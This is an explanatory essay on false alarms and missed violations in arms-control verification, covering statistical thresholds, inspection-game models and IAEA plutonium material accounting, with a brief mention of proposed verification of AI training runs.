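# False alarms and mistaken accusations in treaty verification

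## What an alarm threshold is and which two errors it trades

Verification is how states check whether the parties to an arms control treaty are keeping it. The evidence comes from satellites, seismometers, inspections, bookkeeping and intelligence work, and it is usually ambiguous. An underground nuclear test and an earthquake both shake the ground. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccine or a biological weapon. A government has to decide how much evidence is enough to act on, and it can make two errors. It can suspect a state that has kept its word, or overlook one that has not.

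Nearly all experience with this problem comes from treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but proposals to limit the training of AI systems have now raised it again. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement between the United States and China under which both sides declare any training run above a set amount of computation. He asks how large an undeclared run the monitors must be able to detect, and with what probability.

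### From monitoring to accusation

Verification can move from an instrument reading to a diplomatic charge in four steps. Monitoring is the collection of data. Much of the data comes from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, seismometers and other sensors for watching other states. An alarm is a signal that the data look inconsistent with compliance. An analyst or a computer program can raise one without committing anyone to anything. A compliance finding is a government's or an organisation's formal judgement on whether a party has kept its obligations. An accusation makes that judgement public.

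In 1979 an American satellite recorded a flash of light that brightened and faded much like a nuclear explosion. The recording was an alarm, but it did not establish whether South Africa or anyone else had tested a weapon in the ocean nearby, and commentators argued both sides.

SIPRI's *Verification*, a survey from the Stockholm peace research institute, divides the process further, with separate stages for processing the data, analysing them and identifying the event. It argues that political judgement matters more at each successive stage. People agree fairly easily on what the evidence shows but much less easily on what it means. Part of the difficulty is legal. DeSutter (2009), who ran the US State Department's verification bureau for six years, warns that even very intrusive inspection does little good if policymakers cannot decide whether the treaty forbids the activity they have found.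 A government can also ask the other side for an explanation between the alarm and the finding, often through a consultative commission, where the parties discuss such questions, usually in confidence. SIPRI thought governments did this too seldom.

An error does more harm the further it gets along this chain. A false alarm that an analyst dismisses wastes some hours of work.

### Two overlapping curves

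Suppose a treaty limits what a factory may produce, and a monitor estimates the output from outside. The estimates average 100 units when the factory complies and 130 when it cheats. In both cases they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of them fall within 10 units of the average. The two curves overlap, and an estimate of 115, halfway between the averages, is equally likely to come from a factory that complies as from one that cheats.

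The monitor picks an alarm threshold, the value above which an estimate raises an alarm. The share of the compliance curve to the right of the threshold is α, the probability of a false alarm, which is an alarm about a state that is complying. The share of the violation curve to the left of the threshold is β, the probability of a missed violation. The detection probability, the chance that a violation raises an alarm, is 1 − β.

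| Alarm threshold | α, one estimate | β, one estimate | α, mean of four | β, mean of four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 2.3% | under 0.01% |
| 117 | 4.5% | 9.7% | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| 120 | 2.3% | 15.9% | under 0.01% | 2.3% |

Moving the threshold up or down lowers one error and raises the other. Both fall together only when the monitor gets more data or a better sensor. Averaging four independent estimates halves the scatter, and a sensor twice as precise would have the same effect. (Averaging removes only those errors that vary from one estimate to the next. If the monitor has misjudged how visible emissions relate to output, all four estimates are off by the same amount, both curves are in the wrong place, and the calculated α means little.)

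The monitor can calculate α from a description of compliance alone. To calculate β, it must also specify the violation, because small violations are harder to detect. A factory that cheats by 10 units instead of 30 goes undetected at the threshold of 117 about three times in four. A claim that a verification system has a detection probability of 90% is therefore incomplete unless it includes the size of the violation.

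The claim is also incomplete without α. O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, notes that anyone can detect every violation by declaring one every time, however weak the evidence. Yet official ratings have used the detection probability alone. Harold Brown, the US Secretary of Defense, explained in 1979 that American intelligence agencies graded verification as "high confidence" if the probability of detecting a violation was 90% to 100%, as "low" if it was 10% to 50%, and as "very low" below that.

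O'Neill's remedy is to plot the probability of a correct accusation against the probability of a false one for every threshold the observer might choose. Engineers call the resulting curve the receiver operating characteristic, and it works equally well for alarms. The curve runs from the corner where the observer never accuses anyone to the corner where the observer always does. For a worthless test, the curve is the straight diagonal between these corners. If one system's curve lies entirely above another's, the first system is better for cautious and aggressive observers alike, because both can find a point on it with fewer errors of each kind.

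### The likelihood ratio

When each observation is a single number, a higher number is more suspicious. Real evidence is often a mix, such as a seismic trace, two photographs and a shipping record, and the monitor needs a way to rank these mixes by how suspicious they are. The monitor can use the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the state is violating the treaty divided by the probability of seeing the same evidence if the state is complying.

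Neyman and Pearson, in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proved in 1933 that no other ranking does better. Fix the α that is tolerable. Among all the rules with that α, the rule with the fewest missed violations is to raise an alarm when

p(x | violation) / p(x | compliance) ≥ k

where x is the evidence and k is whatever number brings the false-alarm probability to exactly α. The proof works by exchange. Any rival rule with the same α must ignore some evidence with a ratio above k and react instead to some evidence with a ratio below k. The swap leaves α where it was, but each bit of false-alarm risk now buys less detection.

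A poor choice of rule can noticeably increase the rate of missed detections. Neyman and Pearson compared two tests of whether a population has a stated amount of scatter, each using five measurements and an α of 1%. When the true scatter was double the stated value, their best test missed the difference in 42% of cases, and a test that did not use the population's known average missed it in 49%. When the true scatter was triple the stated value, the rates were 11% and 17%.

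But their theorem covers only one specified alternative. Even when testing an average, no single rule is best at detecting both values that are too high and values that are too low. A state can usually break a treaty in several ways, so whoever designs the test has to decide which violations matter most.

In the factory example, the likelihood ratio is 1 at an estimate of 115, about 1.8 at 117, 4.5 at 120 and 90 at 130. An estimate that barely crosses a threshold of 117 is therefore weak evidence, even though it would be recorded as an alarm just as an estimate of 130 would. This is why O'Neill objects to talking about "detecting" violations or "catching" the other side, since those words suggest a yes-or-no answer when the evidence comes in degrees.

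### Why most alarms can be false

Once an alarm has gone off, a minister will want to know how likely the state is to be cheating. That probability depends on α, β and the base rate, which is how common violations are among all the cases examined.

Suppose that 1 in 100 of 10,000 cases is a violation, and that a system has a detection probability of 90% and an α of 5%. The 100 violations produce 90 alarms, and the 9,900 complying cases produce 495. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or about 15%, are real. Someone who took an α of 5% to mean that any given alarm has a 95% chance of being right would overestimate that chance by a factor of about six.

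The same calculation is quicker with odds. The odds of a violation after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. An alarm from this system has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05, or 18, so odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99. A second alarm, from an independent check with the same error rates, multiplies the odds by 18 again.

| Base rate | Share of alarms that are real | Share still real after a second check confirms the alarm |
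| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 97% |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 77% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 24% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 3% |

At a base rate of 1 in 100, the second check clears all but about 25 of the 495 false alarms, but it also wrongly clears 9 of the 90 real ones, so 19 violations in 100 escape instead of 10. If a monitor instead ran both checks on every case and acted when either one raised an alarm, only 1 violation in 100 would escape, but α would nearly double, to 9.75%.

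The arithmetic also requires the checks to be independent, meaning that an innocent case that misleads one check is no more likely than other innocent cases to mislead the second. A second satellite adds little if analysts interpret its pictures with the same mistaken formula. A different kind of evidence is more useful. O'Neill's example is a seismic network backed by a right to drill for radioactivity wherever the network flags a possible nuclear test. Drilling would bring false alarms close to zero, although some explosions might still go unnoticed.

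Low base rates have also caused problems for screening programmes outside arms control. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined the use of polygraphs to find spies among the staff of American security agencies. If one employee in 1,000 was a spy and the threshold was set to catch 80% of spies, even a test more accurate than the council thought a polygraph could be in the field would wrongly flag about 200 loyal employees for every spy it caught. The base rate mattered more than the test's accuracy or the threshold. In another of the council's calculations, a positive result was right 81% of the time among criminal suspects when half were guilty, but 0.4% of the time among employees when one in 1,000 was a spy.

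For treaties, nobody can look up the base rate. There are few parties and even fewer known violations, and the rate depends on what counts as a case. If every tremor counts, almost all cases are earthquakes. Governments instead use their prior belief about the other side. O'Neill concludes that two officials can study the same evidence, both reason correctly, and reach opposite conclusions because only one of them trusted the other state beforehand.

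### What the errors cost, and who sets the threshold

Even a false alarm that leads only to an inspection does harm. Where a treaty limits the number of inspections, a wasted one leaves one fewer to deter a real violation. The inspected state has to admit foreigners who may learn things unrelated to the treaty. Akira Okada, in his foreword to *Inspection Games over Time* by Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), observes that false alarms often hurt both the inspectorate and the inspected party. A false alarm that leads to an accusation does far more damage. Trust between the parties suffers, and the accused state may retaliate or leave the treaty. The agencies that supplied the evidence will also find it harder to persuade others to take their next warning seriously, and that warning may be correct.

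A missed violation gives the cheating state an advantage that other states do not know they have to answer. It also weakens deterrence, since a state that expects to escape notice has less reason to comply. The National Research Council warns, writing about another field, that people who trust an imperfect screen may relax their other precautions, and the same danger applies to treaty verification.

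O'Neill gives a rule for combining these costs with the evidence. The observer attaches a value to each of the four possible outcomes (accuse or stay silent, when the other side has cheated or has not) and accuses when the expected value of accusing is higher. Rearranged, the rule fixes the cut-off k in the Neyman–Pearson formula:

k = (cost of a false accusation / cost of a missed violation) × (odds of compliance before the evidence)

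In the factory example, with a base rate of 1 in 100, k is 99 if the two errors are equally bad, and the government should accuse at an estimate of about 130. With the same sensor and data, it should accuse at about 123 if a missed violation is ten times worse than a false accusation, and at about 138 if a false accusation is ten times worse. It would miss about a quarter of violations of that size at 123 and almost four-fifths at 138. The same rule explains why the threshold for an alarm should be lower than the threshold for an accusation. If an alarm leads only to a discreet question to the other side, a false one does little harm.

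No statistical method determines how serious a false alarm is relative to a missed violation. Neyman and Pearson recalled Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should require to convict, and wrote that the balance between the errors "must be left to the investigator". Guidance on testing radiation detectors from NIST, the American standards institute, likewise starts from a required false-alarm rate and a statement of acceptable risk, which someone has to provide before the calculation can begin.

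In treaty negotiations, governments decide how much doubt to accept, and they differ. Daley recalls that in early 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could say how often they would confuse an earthquake with an explosion, but neither number followed from that error rate. Each reflected how much remaining doubt that government would accept. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

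Another problem with the formula, which better statistics would not fix, is that it takes the odds of compliance as given. The inspected state chooses whether to comply, and it may know the threshold when it decides.

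## How false alarms change the incentive to comply: inspection games

A government deciding whether to cheat considers both the chance that an inspector will catch it and the trouble that false alarms will cause it if it complies. An inspection game is a mathematical model of this situation in which an inspector chooses a test and the inspected state chooses whether to comply.

The first inspection-game models date from the early 1960s, when the test-ban talks had stalled over whether to allow three inspections a year or seven. According to O'Neill, the game theorists Harold Kuhn, Melvin Dresher and Michael Maschler worked out how an inspector should use a fixed quota of visits. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996) write in *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament* that this early work paid little attention to measurement error. That changed after 1968, when the Non-Proliferation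 Treaty gave inspectors accounts of nuclear material to check.

### When complying pays

Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, start from an ordinary statistical test and add an opponent who can manipulate the data. They solve the resulting game in two steps, which Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang (2013) summarise in *Inspection and crime prevention*. The first step assumes that the state will cheat, using whichever method the inspector's test is most likely to miss. Among all tests with a given false-alarm probability α, the inspector chooses the one with the lowest probability of missing a violation when the state responds this way. This probability, written β(α), is the lowest the inspector can guarantee. To find the best test with Neyman and Pearson's method, someone must first specify the violation, whereas in this game it follows from the state's interest in avoiding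 detection.

In the second step the inspector chooses α and the state chooses whether to cheat at all. The state's payoffs are:

| | No alarm | Alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State complies | 0 | −h |
| State violates | +1 | −b |

The gain from an undetected violation is set to 1, so b = 2 means that a state loses twice as much if detected as it would have gained if undetected. The losses h and b include everything that follows an alarm, from extra inspections to a public accusation.

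A complying state expects −αh. A cheating state expects β − (1 − β)b. Complying is at least as good when

−αh ≥ β − (1 − β)b

which rearranges to

β ≤ (b − αh) / (1 + b)

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, writes d for the gain from an undetected violation and f for the loss from a false alarm, and derives the condition β < (b − fα)/(b + d). Setting d = 1 and f = h gives the condition above, except when the two sides are equal, a case he treats separately. He also assumes that f is smaller than b, so an alarm hurts an innocent state less than a guilty one. If h were larger than b, frequent enough false alarms would make cheating the better choice, because the state would expect punishment either way and could at least gain by cheating.

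Without false alarms the condition is β ≤ b/(1 + b). For b = 2, the inspector has to catch only one violation in three. American intelligence agencies would have graded such a system "low confidence" in 1979, yet it would deter a state with these payoffs.

### An example with normal errors

The table again assumes that readings follow a bell curve and that a violation raises the average by some number of standard deviations. It gives the smallest α at which complying is the better choice when b = 2, with the resulting detection probability in brackets.

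| Shift caused by a violation | h = 0.5 | h = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.03% (33%) | 0.03% (33%) |
| 2 standard deviations | 0.8% (33%) | 0.8% (34%) |
| 1 standard deviation | 8% (35%) | 11% (40%) |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 20% (37%) | 41% (61%) |

In the first row, the inspector can set the alarm threshold 3.43 standard deviations above the average reading under compliance. Innocent readings almost never get that high, but a third of the readings from a violation do. In the third row, the inspector has to lower the threshold to about 1.4 standard deviations to catch a third of violations, and 8% of innocent readings then exceed it.

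The table shows that when false alarms hurt an innocent state more (a higher h), the inspector has to cause more of them. A higher h makes complying less attractive, so the inspector has to make cheating less attractive too, which it can do only by catching more violations. Lowering the threshold hurts a cheating state more than a complying one. In the third row, where h = 2 and α is 8%, one more percentage point of false alarms lowers a complying state's expected payoff by 0.02. It lowers a cheating state's by about 0.07, because readings near the threshold are more than twice as likely under a violation and each extra alarm reduces the cheat's payoff by 1 + b = 3.

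The value of h matters a great deal when the sensor is poor but hardly at all when it is good, because false alarms are then rare. With a poor sensor, an inspector who can make false alarms less damaging, for example by investigating them discreetly, can deter cheating with far fewer of them. In the last row, cutting h from 2 to 0.5 halves the necessary α.

Weak penalties are even harder to make up for. If b falls from 2 to 0.5 while h stays at 0.5, a violation that shifts the reading by one standard deviation requires an α of 47% instead of 8%. Because the other parties were unwilling to punish violators, the inspectorate would then raise alarms about almost half of all compliant states.

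These values of α apply to the whole treaty period. For example, twelve independent monthly tests with an α of 1% each give an overall α of about 11%. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, study an inspector who tests repeatedly while the state spreads its violation over several stages. If neither side cares when detection happens, only the overall α and β matter, and the boundary between complying and cheating is the same as above.

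### Announcing the test in advance

The compliance condition describes how a state responds to a test it expects the inspector to carry out. Whether the inspector will do so is a separate problem.

Avenhaus first lets both sides choose at once. The inspector either tests with a fixed α or does not test. It loses e from a false alarm, a from a detected violation and c from a missed one, where e is the smallest loss and c the largest. Now full compliance cannot last. If the inspector is sure that the state complies, testing can bring only false alarms, so it stops testing. Once it stops, the state cheats, and the inspector has to start again. The only stable outcome is for both to randomise. The odds that the state cheats are then

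[e / (c − a)] × [α / (1 − β)]

Suppose the inspector loses 1 from a false alarm, 2 from a detected violation and 12 from a missed one, with b = 2 and h = 0.5 as before. If α is 10% and a violation shifts the reading by one standard deviation, the detection probability is 39%. The state then cheats about one time in 40, and the inspector tests about 90% of the time.

The formula for how often the state cheats does not include the state's own payoffs. Doubling the penalty b therefore leaves the violation rate at one in 40 but lowers the inspector's testing rate to 53%. Kolokoltsov and colleagues note that the political scientist George Tsebelis made the same point about crime, where heavier penalties reduce policing in equilibrium but do not reduce crime.

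The sensor's quality also cancels out of the odds of cheating after an alarm. Multiplying the odds before the alarm by its likelihood ratio, (1 − β)/α, gives e/(c − a), or 1 to 10 in the example. If a violation shifted the sensor's reading by three standard deviations and α were 1%, the state would cheat only about one time in 750, but the odds after an alarm would still be 1 to 10. The previous section had to take the base rate of cheating as given, but here it falls as the test improves, by just enough to keep the odds after an alarm the same.

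The outcome changes if the inspector commits to a test in advance and the state believes it. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. The state complies whenever the announced α is high enough to satisfy the compliance condition, so the inspector announces the lowest such α, because anything higher only adds false alarms. At that value the state gains nothing by cheating rather than complying, but complying is its only stable response because the inspector would deter cheating by announcing a slightly higher α. In the example, the inspector announces an α of about 8% and always tests, and the state never cheats. The inspector's expected loss falls from 0.30 to 0.08. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive inspection games*, finds the same contrast when an inspector spreads a limited number of visits over many periods. Under leadership the state complies for as long as inspections remain,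 whereas without leadership it randomizes between complying and cheating.

Telling a potential cheat where the threshold is does no harm in this model, because β(α) already assumes that the state uses its best method against the test. The inspector announces how it will test and with what probabilities, but can keep the dates of its visits secret. Avenhaus and Okada point out that various international safeguards systems work this way.

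If the announcement works, nobody cheats, so the inspector knows that every alarm is false. O'Neill objects that a government in this position would do better to keep quiet and preserve the treaty, so the threat to accuse is believable only if something forces the government to carry it out. An inspectorate with written procedures may make the threat believable, because its staff must follow up an alarm whether or not they believe it. A foreign ministry weighing secret intelligence has no such obligation, so the game without commitment probably describes it better.

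### One imperfect inspection over time

Inspectors also want to find a violation early, and a state can choose when to cheat. In *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, Rothenstein and Zamir (2002) study an inspector who has one visit during a fixed period, with an error-free inspection at the end. Their example is a plant that discharges waste, but the structure is the same for a treaty. The longer a violation goes undetected, the more the inspector loses and the plant gains. The plant does not notice the visit unless the inspector raises an alarm.

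Neither side can settle on a date. If the plant always started on 1 March, the inspector would come on 2 March, and if the inspector always came on 2 March, the plant would start on 3 March. Both therefore randomise, and neither acts after a certain point before the end of the period. There is some probability that the plant starts cheating on the very first day, and that probability turns out to equal the average share of the period for which a violation goes undetected. If the visit is free of errors, the share is 1/e, or 37%, which over a year is 19 weeks. (An error-free visit on a known date could do no better than 26 weeks.)

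Rothenstein and Zamir's formula makes it possible to compare the two errors:

| α | β | Average time undetected, over a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 19 weeks |
| 0 | 10% | 21 weeks |
| 5% | 10% | 21 weeks |
| 20% | 10% | 22 weeks |
| 5% | 50% | 32 weeks |

False alarms do harm here because they show the plant's operator that the inspector has used up the only visit, and the operator starts cheating at once. But raising the false-alarm probability α from 5% to 20% loses the inspector less than a week.

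False alarms may matter more in practice than in Rothenstein and Zamir's model, which assumes that one side's loss is the other's gain, that a false alarm does no harm in itself, and that the plant will certainly cheat at some point. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on the same family of models, questions the first assumption because both sides want to avoid false alarms, and adds that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases.

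Avenhaus's version restores both considerations. The state may comply, a false alarm reduces its payoff by h, and the gain from cheating grows with the time before detection, reaching 1 for a full year. If the state can see the inspector arrive, it complies when the penalty b exceeds (1 + αh)/(2 − β). This threshold is half of a full year's gain for an error-free visit, and 54% of it when α is 5%, β is 10% and h is 0.5. If the visit is hidden and error-free, a penalty of 37% is enough.

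The inspector's best plan also changes, from a visit on a fixed date if the state can see the visit to one on a random date if it cannot. If inspections produce no errors, the fixed date is the middle of the year. Avenhaus was surprised that changing what the state observes made so much difference, and he concluded that nobody can safely predict the solution of a new inspection problem from the solutions of old ones.

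### Can a better system give more ambiguous evidence?

In the game without commitment, a better sensor doesn't change how convincing an alarm is, but O'Neill argued in 1991 that it can make alarms less convincing. He was responding to Reagan administration officials, including Eugene Rostow, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Rostow had promised in 1981 to seek verification provisions that would minimize ambiguous situations, and he meant to do this through more intense verification. O'Neill uses "ambiguity" to mean uncertainty about whether the other side has complied, so it is greatest when the chances are 50–50.

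In his model, the state's gain from successful cheating lies somewhere between 0 and 1, and only the state knows the figure. It loses 1 if it cheats and the observer accuses it, and nothing if the accusation is false. The observer gets 1 if the state complies and there is no accusation, 0 if it makes an accusation, and −1 if it misses a violation. It sees one indicator, which signals either guilt or innocence, and then decides whether to accuse. O'Neill compares two indicators:

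| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signals guilt if the state cheats | 30% | 76% |
| Signals guilt if the state complies | 20% | 10% |
| Probability that the state cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Probability of cheating after a guilty signal | 63% | 50% |
| Probability of cheating after an innocent signal | 50% | 3% |

The improved indicator is better in both respects and cuts cheating by more than three-quarters. Yet when it signals guilt, the observer is less sure of a violation than it would have been with the old indicator. The likelihood ratio of a guilty signal has risen from 1.5 to 7.6, but the prior odds of cheating have fallen from about 1.14 to 0.13, because the state is less willing to cheat against a better indicator. The fall in the prior odds outweighs the rise in the likelihood ratio.

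Bayes' rule confirms these probabilities, but the maximum ambiguity depends on the payoffs O'Neill chose. With the improved indicator, the observer accuses after 62% of guilty signals. It would mix like this only if accusing and staying silent were equally good, which with O'Neill's payoffs happens when the probability of cheating is exactly 50%. If the observer lost 9 instead of 1 from a missed violation, the same calculation would give a probability of cheating of 16% after a guilty signal from the old indicator and 10% after one from the new indicator. The improved indicator would still make a guilty signal less convincing, but it would leave the observer less uncertain, because 10% is further from 50% than 16% is.

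The comparison also covers only guilty signals, and an official who remembered only those would think the improved indicator worse. The improved indicator produces a guilty signal in about 18% of cases, and in the other 82% the observer can be almost certain that the state has complied. With the original indicator, the probability that the state has complied is never far from 50%, whatever the signal.

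O'Neill reports that the observer's expected benefit rises from 0.73 to 0.89. The payoffs he lists give values of about 0 and 0.77, so the improvement is larger than he claims. With the same payoffs, an observer that could commit in advance to accusing after 66% of guilty signals, instead of 62%, would deter every type of state in the model and raise its benefit to 0.93. The observer cannot make this commitment in O'Neill's game, because once nobody cheats it no longer has a reason to accuse.

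He has shown only that a better system *can* be more ambiguous, but that is enough to support his claim that ambiguity is a poor measure of a verification system. The amount of cheating is not a reliable measure either. In another of his examples, a better indicator, which both sides prefer, raises the probability of cheating from 12.5% to 14.3% but cuts false accusations from 24% to 10% of the cases in which the state complies. The new indicator is most accurate when the observer is cautious, so the observer becomes more cautious and the state takes slightly more risks.

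O'Neill applied the model to the flash that an American satellite recorded in 1979. Some commentators doubted that it was a nuclear test because the ocean there would have been unusually rough, making it an unlikely site. But a state that wanted to hide a test might choose an unlikely site for that very reason. In O'Neill's model, any added difficulty makes cheating less likely, so the observer should demand stronger evidence before it accuses, which supports the doubters. However, O'Neill treats the difficulty as fixed, so his result does not cover a state that could choose among several sites and might accept rough water for a better chance of escaping suspicion.

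### Unknown payoffs and divided governments

Inspection games have worked best where the payoffs are public. Avenhaus analysed ticket checks on Munich's public transport, where the fare and the fine are both known. A passenger has nothing to gain from fare-dodging if the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine, and Munich's figures came close to this. But the model also implies that fines should just cover the cost of the inspectors, and the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus suggests that one reason is that habitual fare-dodgers learn to recognise the inspectors.

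Treaties don't state how much each side values the possible outcomes. Okada writes in his foreword to Avenhaus and Krieger that an inspector who assumes the other side will cheat can plan with technical quantities such as detection probabilities, but that deterrence requires political ones. Mistakes about the political quantities matter because the best announced test gives the state only just enough reason to comply. In the one-standard-deviation example, an inspector who believes that b is 2 sets α at about 8%. If b is actually 1.5, the state cheats. To deter cheating in both cases, the inspector has to raise α to about 12% and accept about 50% more false alarms.

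The gain from cheating is just as uncertain, and it depends on the size of the violation. If a state shrinks its violation from three standard deviations to one, the inspector needs an α of 8% instead of 0.03%, provided the smaller violation is worth as much to the state. If the smaller violation is worth only a third as much, an α of 2% is enough.

Officials have raised the more basic objection that the models treat a state that has ratified a treaty as a potential cheat. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what the state would get by cheating. The logic is fair, but it assumes that a single decision-maker compares the two options. A weapons laboratory may break a treaty without its government's approval and gain a larger budget while the foreign ministry bears the penalty. The values of b and h for the state as a whole are then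 a poor guide to how the laboratory will behave.

The accusing side is divided as well. In 1987 the Reagan administration listed twelve Soviet violations or likely violations of arms control agreements, and the Arms Control Association, a private American group that supports such agreements, published a reply to each. O'Neill counted six disputes about the facts, two about the meaning of the treaty and two about both. The administration and the Association agreed that a radar at Krasnoyarsk was a violation. O'Neill adds that opponents of arms control sometimes made accusations in the hope of weakening the treaties. His model leaves these opponents out because it assumes that the observer's most preferred outcome is a treaty that both sides keep. Someone who wants to end the treaty can gain even from a false accusation, and better evidence will not make such a person more careful.

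## Plutonium accounting: a regime that sets its false-alarm rate in advance

An inspectorate that announces its test beforehand has to choose a false-alarm rate, α. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, does this before it tests a plant's accounts. *Unsafeguardable*, a study by the American non-proliferation research group NPEC, says that plants that process nuclear material in bulk are the hardest to check.

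### Material unaccounted for

Inspectors can count finished fuel assemblies. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium, holds its material as liquids and powders. Its staff have to weigh, sample and analyse them, and every measurement has some error. The operator takes stock at intervals, usually once a year, and calculates

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock)

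If a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and ends with 360 kg, then 40 kg is unaccounted for. In a store of sealed items this figure should be zero, and anything else needs an explanation. In a plant that handles plutonium in bulk it is rarely zero, and it is sometimes negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) gives the expected standard error in this figure as 1% of the material for a plutonium reprocessing plant, 0.5% for a plant that makes plutonium fuel and 25% for a waste store.

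A state that wants to divert plutonium can keep honest books and hope that the shortfall passes for measurement error. Or it can falsify the books so that nothing seems to be missing. Inspectors guard against falsification by measuring a random sample of containers themselves. For a store with N containers, the Agency calculates the number to check as

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where D is the number of containers a state would have to empty to get the amount it wants. With 200 cans of 2 kg each, a state needs four cans for 8 kg, and inspectors who check 88 cans have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four. (The formula assumes that they always recognise an empty can. If the state skims a little from many cans instead, the inspectors need much more precise measurements.)

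A real shortfall in honestly kept books is harder to deal with, because the alarm threshold depends on how well the operator measures. A careless operator has a larger standard error and therefore a higher threshold, so more plutonium could be stolen without raising an alarm. The Agency therefore compares each plant's error with the international standard, and it treats a failure to follow agreed measurement standards as suspicious in itself.

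### Looking for 8 kilograms in 8 tonnes

The Agency measures its performance against the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kg, which allows for manufacturing losses. NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reproduces estimates that a 20-kiloton weapon needs only 6 kg of plutonium if its designers have little technical skill and 3 kg if they have a lot.

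The IAEA aims to detect diversion of separated plutonium within one month, since a state with everything prepared might need only one to three weeks to turn plutonium oxide into metal weapon parts. In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Lyman (2005) traces the agency's error-rate goals to a 1970s advisory group, which settled on a false-alarm probability (α) of 5% and a detection probability of 90% to 95%. The IAEA now gives 1% as a typical α. It keeps the figure low to limit the false leads its inspectors have to investigate.

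For a plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, the annual balance has a standard error of 80 kg, ten times the 8 kg "significant quantity" the Agency wants to detect. With a false-alarm rate (α) of 5%, the alarm threshold is 1.645 standard errors above zero, or 132 kg. To have a 95% chance of triggering the alarm, a real loss must exceed that threshold by another 1.645 standard errors, for a total of 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

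| α | Alarm threshold | Loss detected 95% of the time | Chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 132 kg | 263 kg | 6.1% |
| 1% | 186 kg | 318 kg | 1.3% |

An alarm is thus almost as likely when nothing is missing (5%) as when 8 kg are (6.1%).

The inputs are realistic. The Agency's 1% figure dates from the 1970s, and the 2022 glossary still uses it. In 1990, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made the same calculation for Japan's planned Rokkasho plant and got 246 kg, which implies that about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium would pass through the plant each year. A loss of 246 kg would raise an alarm 95% of the time, and the alarm threshold is half that amount. Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, took up Miller's argument 15 years later and misinterprets the 246 kg as the loss needed before anyone could be 95% certain of a diversion. How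 certain anyone could be after an alarm depends on the base rate of diversion.

Miller concluded that the Agency could not meet its own goal at large plants. The Agency had conceded this by adopting a looser standard, the "accountancy verification goal", based on what the instruments of the day could detect. The term had disappeared from the Agency's criteria by 1991. Lyman suspects that dropping it may have served to hide an embarrassing number.

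He also suggests that the Agency should accept more false alarms, as travellers have done at airports since 2001. That would not help with an annual balance. To detect a loss of 8 kg 95% of the time with a standard error of 80 kg, the Agency would have to set α at 94%, which would raise an alarm at nearly every plant with no plutonium missing. To achieve the same detection rate with α at 5%, it would need measurements 33 times more precise. Under the compliance condition in the previous section, a detection probability of 6% deters only a state that would lose at least 15 times as much from being caught as it would gain from the plutonium.

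### Closing the books more often

Miller suggested that the operator could reduce the error by closing the books every week, because much less plutonium would then pass through the plant between stocktakes. But with an α of 5% per test, the chance of at least one false alarm in twelve monthly tests is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The last column of the table shows the effect of the Agency raising the threshold to bring that yearly chance back to 5%.

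| Books closed | Standard error | Chance of a false alarm in a year, α = 5% per test | Chance of detecting 8 kg taken between two stocktakes, yearly chance of a false alarm = 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly | 80 kg | 5% | 6% |
| Monthly | 6.7 kg | 46% | 8% |
| Weekly | 1.5 kg | 93% | 98% |

Monthly accounts bring almost no improvement once the Agency controls for false alarms, while weekly accounts nearly solve the problem. However, the table assumes that the error is always 1% of what has passed through the plant since the last stocktake. Each stocktake also adds an error that does not shrink with the interval, so the figure for weekly accounts is too optimistic.

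The table also assumes that errors in different periods are independent. A badly calibrated scale makes the same error every month, so false alarms come in clusters and the chance of at least one in a year is below 46%. An error in the closing stock affects two balances in opposite directions, because that stock is also the next period's opening stock. If the operator overstates it in March, a real loss that month can go unnoticed, and the April balance will show a loss that never happened.

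A state can evade frequent accounting by taking a little plutonium at a time. If it removes 8 kg in twelve equal portions, each monthly balance shifts by a tenth of its standard error. Monthly tests with an α of 5% then raise at least one alarm in 53% of years, compared with 46% when nothing is missing. The Agency therefore also adds up the balances over several periods and looks for a trend. Random errors partly cancel in the sum, but calibration errors accumulate in the same way as losses from a slow theft.

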